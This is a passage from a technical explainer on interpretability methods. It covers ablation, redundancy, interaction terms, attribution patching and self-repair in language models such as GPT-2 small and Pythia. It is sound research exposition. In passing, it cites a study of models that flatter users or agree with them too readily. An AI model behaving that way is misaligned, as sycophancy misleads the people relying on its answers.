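On questions about the colour in the image, the group ablation changed only 2.4% of Qwen-VL 7B's answers and 0.8% of PaliGemma 3B's, so it did not simply disable the models.

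In Qwen-VL 7B, most of the flips required ablating more than one head. Individual heads still contributed, since Lietzow and colleagues found that ablating just one reduced the remembered colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, even when the answer stayed the same.

The 85.5% also does not establish that the heads can replace one another. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 6 logits and each of 21 heads independently adds 0.5 to that lead. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 5.5, so the answer stays the same. Removing all 21 subtracts 10.5 and flips the answer, even though no head compensates for another. A joint reduction in the lead larger than the sum of the 21 separate reductions would be evidence of redundancy.

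### Six neurons and their 64 combinations

Researchers can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial".

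On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The researchers also kept these six and removed every other MLP neuron in those layers, except four that are active on many kinds of text. The median divergence was only 0.053, so the six neurons preserved most of what those layers contributed to the prediction.

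To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passed both tests. They kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers switched off, except the four generally active ones, and tested all 64 subsets of the group. The table shows some of the results, with each neuron labeled by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
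| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing only the neuron in layer 14 raises the divergence by at most 0.01 while the other five are present. Keeping only this neuron of the six lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86% of the distance to the full group's result. The neuron is therefore involved in the behaviour, since an uninvolved neuron would make no difference in any combination, but the other five can almost fully make up for its absence.

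Shilov and colleagues describe this arrangement as "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. It resembles the capped sum above. The contributions may still add in the logits. Once words beginning with a vowel have nearly all the probability, raising their logits further barely changes the distribution, so KL divergence alone cannot distinguish additive contributions from a true OR inside the network.

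Redundancy varies between small groups. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers therefore have to measure redundancy for each group, but testing every subset soon becomes impractical. The 21 promoting heads in Qwen-VL 7B, for example, have more than two million subsets.

### Routes that add different information

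Several routes can support the same answer while carrying different information. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, described an early example in Pythia-2.8b, a language model that completed prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component's output directly raised the logits of possible answers. For attention heads, they also separated the contributions from different words in the prompt.

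They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads read from "The Colosseum" and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read from "is in the country of" and raise many countries, without favouring the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also raise many answers of the requested type.

Suppose the subject heads add 3 logits to both "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain". Together they give "Italy" 5, "Rome" 3 and "Spain" 2, so "Italy" comes out ahead even though each group alone leaves it tied with another answer.

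Some subject heads supply their fact even when it is irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". No single head has to produce the answer, and here the other contributions outweigh the irrelevant fact.

Patching a subject head here can have a partial effect because the head supplies only one part of the sum. A patch that changes only the landmark will also barely affect the relation heads, whose output hardly depends on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top relation heads, performance did not fall on average.

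Removing a relation head therefore removes different information than removing a subject head, even though both heads raise the correct answer's logit. To distinguish this from redundancy, researchers need to check which other answers each head raises. Two redundant heads should favour the same set of answers, whereas subject and relation heads overlap mainly on the correct one.

### Removing a feature from all its carriers

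When many components carry the same feature, an alternative to testing combinations is to remove the feature's direction from their combined output. If x is that output and u is a direction of length 1, the ablated output is

x′ = x − (x · u)u.

Subtracting the part of x along u removes it from every component's contribution at once, because x is the sum of what the components write. If 50 neurons contribute equally to the feature, ablating one leaves 98% of it, while subtracting the part along u leaves none.

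Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compares the two approaches in a small language model. Part of each MLP layer consists of units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two learned signals. One unit in the first layer distinguishes frequent tokens such as "the" and commas from content words such as "Antonio". Ablating it changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats. (A rise of one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls, on average, by a factor of about 2.7.)

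In the whole layer's output, removing the direction that separates the two kinds of token did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, and the damage was 1.6 times as large on the frequent tokens as elsewhere. For another unit, which marks sentence boundaries, the corresponding figures were 228 and 4.2. Oskin concludes that the features matter even though the individual units are redundant, and that single-unit ablations understate the features' importance.

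The comparison with a random direction is weak, though. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction usually captures little of the variation in the layer's output, so removing it has almost no effect. A stricter control would remove another direction along which the output varies as much as it does along u. Removing u also removes any other information that lies along it, and doesn't stop a later layer from computing the feature again.

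### What a joint ablation has to show

A partial effect does not by itself show that a component is redundant. Testing for redundancy also requires intervening on the other components that might do the same job. If either of two components is enough (an OR), ablating each alone does little, and ablating both does more damage than the sum of the separate effects. If both are needed (an AND), ablating both does less damage than that sum, because the second ablation disrupts a computation that the first has already disrupted.

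Some studies call the second pattern "redundant". *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which examines how models flatter users or agree with them too readily, divides the damage from ablating heads together by the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately. It labels the heads "redundant" if the ratio is below 1 and "synergistic" if it is above 1, so a perfect OR is synergistic and a perfect AND is redundant.

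Ablating two heads in layer 22 together gave a KL divergence of 0.004, while the divergences from ablating each head alone summed to 0.019. At least one head must therefore have had a separate effect of 0.0095 or more, and ablating the other head as well undid over half of that damage. This result would make more sense if the two heads' outputs partly cancelled. *Gotta Catch them all* treats the heads as backups for each other, but interchangeable heads would not produce this pattern.

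Logit difference is a better measure for this test than accuracy or KL divergence. Even when contributions add in the logits, their joint effect on accuracy or KL divergence can exceed the sum of their separate effects, as happened with flipped answers in the 21-head example.

A large joint effect can also result from general damage from removing so many components. Researchers check for this by ablating random groups of the same size, ideally with the same number of components in each layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for groups of heads that help models predict the second occurrence of a random token sequence. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the benefit of repetition, while ablating a random group of the same size, drawn from the remaining heads, destroyed 2.9%.

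In GPT-Neo, by contrast, random groups destroyed 63.5% when matched for size and 97.1% when matched by layer. Joint ablation there provides little evidence about the chosen heads, because the model is fragile in general. In Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched control destroyed 90.5%, but it was not an independent comparison. The chosen group contained more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the control had to reuse 222 of the chosen heads.

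Comparison with random groups can also change how we interpret a small effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested a model of gene activity whose attention heads seemed to identify which genes regulate others. Ablating these heads affected performance less than ablating 20 random heads, which reduced it significantly. The random control makes it more likely that the selected heads were unimportant for the task, whereas the small effect alone might have suggested that the model had spare copies of the regulatory information.

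The control has to match the claim being tested. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected five heads in GPT-2 small using half of a set of word-copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating the heads one at a time raised the loss by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random groups in either control raised the loss as much as the selected five.

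This shows that the five heads matter individually, but it doesn't show whether they are redundant, because each random group's score, like theirs, was an average of single-head effects. The heads may not be specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139 nats, and about 8% of random groups had a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, which about 27% of random groups matched or exceeded.

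The evidence for redundancy is how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, so both need to be measured for the random groups too. Oskin found that ablating the logical units in every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from ablating them one layer at a time summed to about 3.5. Ablating the same number of ordinary units in each layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage was not specific to the logical units. The excess of about 1.7 nats would be evidence of redundancy among the logical units only if ordinary units showed a smaller excess.

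Even a clear excess does not show whether the other components already carried the information or began to carry it only after the ablation. Comparing their outputs in the intact and ablated runs can distinguish the two cases.

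## Interactions between components

In the earlier example, where the output is the product of two signals, the normalised effect of one signal was 33% when denoised and 67% when noised. The figures differ because raising one signal from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output when the other signal is 1, but adds 2 when the other is 2. Components interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show how to calculate this interaction from four runs of the model.

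### Measuring an interaction with four runs

The output measure is f(m, r) when the component has value m and the rest of the model has value r, where 1 means clean and 0 means corrupted. "The rest of the model" means everything that enters the residual stream around the component, including the other heads in its layer if the component is an attention head. Later layers recompute as usual in every run.

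| Run | Output measure | In the product example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | f(1,1) | 4 |
| Denoised: corrupted run with the component's clean value | f(1,0) | 2 |
| Noised: clean run with the component's corrupted value | f(0,1) | 2 |
| Corrupted | f(0,0) | 1 |

These four values give three quantities:

- Pure indirect effect (PIE) = f(1,0) − f(0,0), the effect of the component while the rest stays corrupted.
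- Pure direct effect (PDE) = f(0,1) − f(0,0), the effect of the rest while the component stays corrupted.
- Interaction (INT) = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

Adding them up gives f(1,1) − f(0,0), so

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT.

Denoising measures the PIE. Noising measures f(1,1) − f(0,1), and substituting the definitions gives

noising effect = PIE + INT.

In the product example, all three quantities equal 1 and the total effect is 3. The two signals' shares add up to less than 100% under denoising, because neither share includes the interaction, and to more than 100% under noising, because both include it.

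Interactions can also be negative. For two heads that each contribute 0.7 to a sum capped at 1, the interaction is 1 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.4. The interaction is 1 for an AND, where both pure effects are 0, and −1 for an OR, where both pure effects are 1.

The decomposition comes from epidemiology, where researchers ask how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate it with clownfish, which are all born male. One male in a group turns female, and the group then produces offspring. Here the males are the cause, the female is the intermediate step, and the offspring are the outcome. Offspring require both the males and the female, so the whole effect is interaction. By contrast, radiation that damages the gonads has a pure indirect effect on fertility, because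 the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for what noising measures, but Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition corresponds to denoising, so a paper that reports a natural indirect effect may have measured either.

### What makes an interaction large

Let z be the residual stream just after the component has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the output measure that the later layers compute from z. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean moves the component's contribution to z by δ_M and the rest's contribution by δ_B. If z′ is the stream in the corrupted run, the four runs have the values z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B, which form the corners of a parallelogram. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

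INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The denoising effect is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and the noising effect is the change along the opposite side. The two effects can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M changes as we move in the direction δ_B, and the second derivatives measure that change. The interaction is therefore limited by how far the component moves, how far the rest moves and how curved the later layers are.

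For a one-dimensional example, let Ψ(z) = z², z′ = 1, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the interaction should be 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The output is 1 at z′, 4 after adding δ_M, 9 after adding δ_B and 16 after adding both. Denoising therefore has an effect of 4 − 1 = 3, noising has an effect of 16 − 9 = 7, and the difference is 4. If we halve δ_M and δ_B, the interaction falls from 4 to 1, while the denoising effect falls only from 3 to 1.25.

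The interaction is zero if either the component or the rest doesn't change between the two prompts. It is also zero if their effects add, as they always do when the later layers are linear over the parallelogram. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also moved the patched activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and found that the size of each interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

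### Why similar prompts and compiled models hide interactions

Prompts that differ by one word usually produce similar internal states, so noising and denoising both make small changes and should rank components in nearly the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all attention heads using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

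| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
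| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The lowest correlations need some caution because they cover every head. Many heads in a large model may have almost no effect on the task, and the order of those heads would be close to arbitrary.

Using similar prompts reduces interactions partly because it leaves some of the mechanism untested. When the names in an IOI sentence are swapped, one name still occurs twice, so heads that detect repetition output much the same information in both runs. None of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 when noising uses these prompts, but induction head 5.5 ranks second when it uses prompts with three unrelated names.

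Interactions are hard to see in compiled models for a different reason. Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers already know the model's mechanism. The compiled model stores each program variable in its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only if one operation uses both the patched variable and something else that differs between the prompts, such as when it compares two counts.

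Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A method for finding circuits can therefore score well on this benchmark without accounting for interactions.

### The heads that each ranking misses

For the IOI task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the four runs for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names. The total effect, which they measured by ablating all 144 heads, was 3.68 logits. Ablating all the heads is equivalent to replacing the whole prompt because only attention heads move information between tokens, so replacing all of their outputs leaves the last token in the same state as in the corrupted run.

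Denoising name mover 9.9 has an effect equal to 70% of that total, and noising it has an effect of 8%. The table gives the effects in logits for 9.9 and seven other heads, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
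| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3rd) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10th) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5th) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62nd) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7th) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144th) |

Corrupting the output of name mover 9.6 raises the logit difference by 0.473, so noising makes this head look harmful. Noising also understates the importance of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. These heads rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

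Denoising misses most of the heads earlier in the circuit. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by noising effect, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by PIE. These heads help direct the name movers' attention, but the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so redirecting attention within it can't bring either name to the output. Restoring a name mover's output works much better because that output already carries "Mary".

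A researcher who ranked heads by only one method would therefore identify a different circuit depending on the method. Averaging also hides variation between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than the magnitude of its mean.

### Changing two components together

The interaction above is between one component and everything else. When researchers ablate components A and B together, a second kind of interaction appears:

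joint effect = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B.

The cross-interaction is also the change in A's noising effect when B is ablated. It is positive if the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

For an AND, the two kinds of interaction have opposite signs. To see this, suppose A and B are the only components, so that B is "the rest" from A's point of view. The joint effect is then f(1,1) − f(0,0). Subtracting the two noising effects leaves

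cross-interaction = f(0,1) + f(1,0) − f(1,1) − f(0,0) = −INT.

The interaction (INT) is A's effect with B clean minus A's effect with B corrupted, and the cross-interaction is the same subtraction in the opposite order. An AND therefore has an interaction of +1 and a cross-interaction of −1, and an OR has the reverse. In a real model, A and B are only two of many components, so the two values are not exact opposites, but their signs often still differ.

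The S-inhibition heads, for example, use information from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, so the arrangement resembles an AND. All of these heads have positive interactions with the rest of the model. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one head from the other three groups, every cross-interaction was negative. For heads 8.6 and 5.5, the separate noising effects sum to 2.296 and the cross-interaction is −0.503, so ablating both lowers the logit difference by about 1.79.

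Cross-interactions can also correct a description of a circuit. An earlier study of the Greater-Than task described the early MLP layers in GPT-2 small as mostly a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it. In a pure chain, ablating one layer should reduce the effect of ablating another. This held for MLP 0 paired with each of the next three layers, but not for MLP 1 paired with MLP 2. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the output measure by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that the two layers partly do the same job.

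With more than two components, the joint effect includes a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million of these terms.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe a sampling method that avoids testing every subset. It draws random sets that include each component with probability p, ablates each set, and compares the average effect of sets that contain a given component with that of sets that don't. If components interact only in pairs, the difference equals the component's separate effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. Kramár and colleagues treat the second term as a bias. Repeating the procedure with a different p would allow that sum to be estimated, although positive and negative interactions could cancel within it.

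### Why ablating more heads can do less damage

On the same 1,000 IOI prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit had the larger effect on 860 of the prompts. Normalised by the effect of ablating all heads, the circuit's effect is 129%.

We can treat the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as another:

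| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The cross-interaction is −2.52. Ablating the 118 other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been ablated. These heads therefore help the model only when the circuit is intact, and otherwise push it towards the wrong name.

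Ablating every head reproduces the output for the corrupted prompt, which mentions neither "Mary" nor "John", so the two names should have similar logits. Ablating only the circuit removes the heads that suppress "John", while the other 118 heads still process the original sentence. The logit for "John" is then about one higher than the logit for "Mary", possibly because "John" occurs twice in the sentence.

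Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already found a similar result when they removed connections instead of whole heads. When they replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit in both the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Although the corrupted run is a natural reference point for a patch, the model can produce worse outputs than it does in that run.

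### Components that work against each other

Scores above 100% can also arise without any interaction. Suppose A adds 6 logits to the right answer's lead, B subtracts 2, and nothing else affects it. The total effect is 4, so patching A scores 150% and patching B scores −50%, whether by noising or denoising. Patching both scores 100%. If B subtracted 6 instead, patching both would have no effect, even though each component changes the lead by 6 logits.

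The IOI circuit contains such opposing components. The PIEs of the three name movers sum to 4.48 logits, while those of the two negative name movers sum to −2.46. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model to hedge, because training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. These heads limit how much a researcher can infer from a group ablation, since a group that contains both kinds of head may have a small joint effect because their effects cancel.

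Opposing components also make the signs of cross-interactions harder to interpret. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the noising effect of negative name mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62, so 10.7 depends on 8.6, as in an AND. But the cross-interaction is positive (+0.63) because a negative effect has moved closer to zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same sign for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. A positive cross-interaction is evidence of redundancy only if both components push the output in the same direction.

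### How gradient estimates miss cancelling effects

Patching every component separately takes one run of the model for each, which becomes expensive with millions of neurons. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It calculates the gradient of the output measure with respect to every component in one backward pass, then multiplies each gradient by the change that a patch would make:

estimated effect = gradient × (patched value − original value).

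The gradient estimate of a patch's effect is exact if the output responds linearly. Kramár et al. (2024) found that it can fail badly when a component's effects cancel. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so that patching the component changes the output by 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is a tenth of the true effect.

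GradDrop reduces this cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It works because some of the passes omit one of the opposing routes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asked for Barcelona's country, GradDrop corrected three especially large misses among the neurons. Two of these had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts also reduced the problem because a component's effects rarely cancel to the same extent on every prompt.

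Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the errors to curvature in general. They show that the main error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the component and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. This resembles the formula for INT, except that δ appears on both sides of H. The error comes from curvature along the component's own change, while the interaction comes from curvature between that change and the change in the rest.

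Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost unrelated to it. In the IOI task, previous-token head 4.11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. Adding the missing curvature term moved it up to 12th in the estimate.

Exact patches are still useful for checking these estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example. By measuring a sample of effects exactly and using the errors to adjust the other estimates, they reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%. Even perfect estimates of separate effects do not show what happens when several components change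 together. Calculating the second-order cross terms for n components would take on the order of n² further computations, and higher-order terms would remain.

### Whether to remove interactions or study them

Every way of eliminating the interaction to isolate a single head's contribution has a drawback. Using only denoising excludes most of the heads that direct the name movers' attention. Using very similar prompts leaves part of the mechanism unchanged between the runs. Testing every combination of components avoids both problems but is impossible for large models.

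Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should study interactions instead of trying to remove them, as Ikram and VanderWeele recommended for medicine. In the IOI circuit, interactions help distinguish the name movers, which have negative interactions, from the heads that supply information to them, which have positive ones. When a head's effect depends strongly on other components, that dependence is part of how the model works, and averaging it away would misrepresent the head.

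An interaction's sign does not identify a mechanism. Negative name movers and induction heads both have positive interactions, although their roles are quite different. Wang and colleagues had already established what the heads did, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs. They acknowledge that interactions will be harder to interpret in models whose functions are spread across many components. The strongest evidence for their approach comes from one circuit in a small model.

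Reporting both the noising and the denoising effect is a reasonable compromise. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every component, so the second measurement adds only one patched run per component and prompt pair. If the two effects differ, a claim about the component's importance has to specify the state of the rest of the model. Even if they agree, the component may still interact strongly with particular other components. For example, backup head 10.2 has an interaction of only −0.07 with the rest of the model as a whole, but its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

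## Backup heads and self-repair

After an ablation, later heads and MLP layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream, and these new outputs may restore part of the lost answer. Because of this self-repair, ablating a component can have a small effect even when it supplied most of the answer.

### Direct effect and total effect

A component's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit difference, without passing through any later component. The total effect of ablating it is the fall in the logit difference after everything downstream has recomputed. Self-repair is the gap between them:

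self-repair = direct effect − total effect

In this invented example, a head supplies two thirds of the logit difference:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 2.0 | 0 |
| A later head that writes the same answer | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A later head that suppresses the answer | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.4 |

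The direct effect is 2.0, but the total effect is 0.6, so self-repair makes up for 70% of the loss. Of the 1.4 logits restored, 0.9 come from a head that contributes more and 0.5 from a head that suppresses less. A researcher who measured only the final output would credit the ablated head with 20% of the logit difference.

The gap can also be negative. An S-inhibition head directs the attention of the name movers, so ablating it weakens their contributions as well as its own. When a component has backups and also feeds other later components, ablating it strengthens the backups' contributions and weakens those of the other components, and these changes partly cancel in the total effect.

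Self-repair in the IOI circuit is larger than in the invented example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and measured each group's direct contribution before and after. The last two columns of the table and the row for everything other than attention heads are calculated from their figures.

| Source | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
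|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers directly supply 2.52 of the 2.57 logits, yet removing them lowers the total by only 0.28 because self-repair makes up for about 89% of their direct effect. The eight heads that researchers call backups account for only half of the repair, and other heads, including the two negative name movers, account for the rest.

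### How researchers discovered self-repair

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they mean-ablated the three name movers and the logit difference fell by only about 5%. They looked for heads outside the known groups that now had a direct effect above a 2% threshold, and labelled eight of them backup name movers. They described this choice as arbitrary. Because the threshold applied only to a head's contribution after the ablation, a head could pass without having changed.

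In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt from the same task, a later attention layer contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's favoured token, lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cannot explain the redundancy because the model was trained without it.

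*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one mechanism in detail. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers, lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. Ablating the name movers weakens the earlier layers' prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to this mechanism.

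These studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead used ordinary text and ablated individual heads in several families of models, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Self-repair usually restored only part of the head's direct effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They attributed some of the repair to the final normalisation step and some to small sets of MLP neurons that oppose a head's output and do so less after its ablation. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

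### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating one head at a time tends to miss backups, because a backup may do little while the name movers are present. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a primary set of heads, here the three name movers. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect:

score = E(effect with the primary set removed) − E(effect in the intact model)

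An effect is a vector v that lists the change in every token's logit. E converts it to a single size:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives to token i, and Gong and colleagues average the result over prompts. E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by these probabilities, so changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. If every logit rises by the same amount, E is zero, as it should be, because the output probabilities do not change.

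Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 80%, and ablating a head changes only the logit for "Mary". A logit change of 0.2 has a size of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0064, and a change of 1 has a size of 0.16. A head whose effect grows from 0.2 to 1 when the name movers are missing therefore scores 0.16 − 0.0064, or about 0.154. A head whose effect is 1 whether or not the name movers are present scores 0, even if it is important. The score captures all of a candidate's interactions with the primary set together.

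Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. Random rankings have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | Model state used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop, the gradient estimate described earlier | Intact | 0.665 |
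| Size of effect alone | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the GradDrop estimate | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since GradDrop does almost as well with the same comparison. The increase from 0.665 to 0.941 also reflects extra information, because conditional co-ablation requires knowing which heads are the name movers.

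Recovering the backup heads depends on which heads are missing, and a disturbance of similar size is not enough. Gong and colleagues selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Using these sets as the primary set lowered the AUC to about 0.40.

The ranking has an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads are known backups. A much simpler measure, the correlation between a head's output size and that of the name movers in the intact model, reaches an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. It identifies heads that are active together with the name movers, which are not necessarily the heads whose effects grow when the name movers are ablated.

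The labels are also a concern because Wang and colleagues chose them by looking at what remained after ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues built a second reference set using only the intact model, selecting heads that attend to the right name, copy names and contribute little. Three of the five heads were known backups, and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation recovered this set with an AUC of 0.983.

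Joint ablation confirms that the two groups can partly stand in for each other:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together reduces the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of removing heads in random groups of the same size are roughly additive. About half of the original logit difference remains after all 11 heads are removed.

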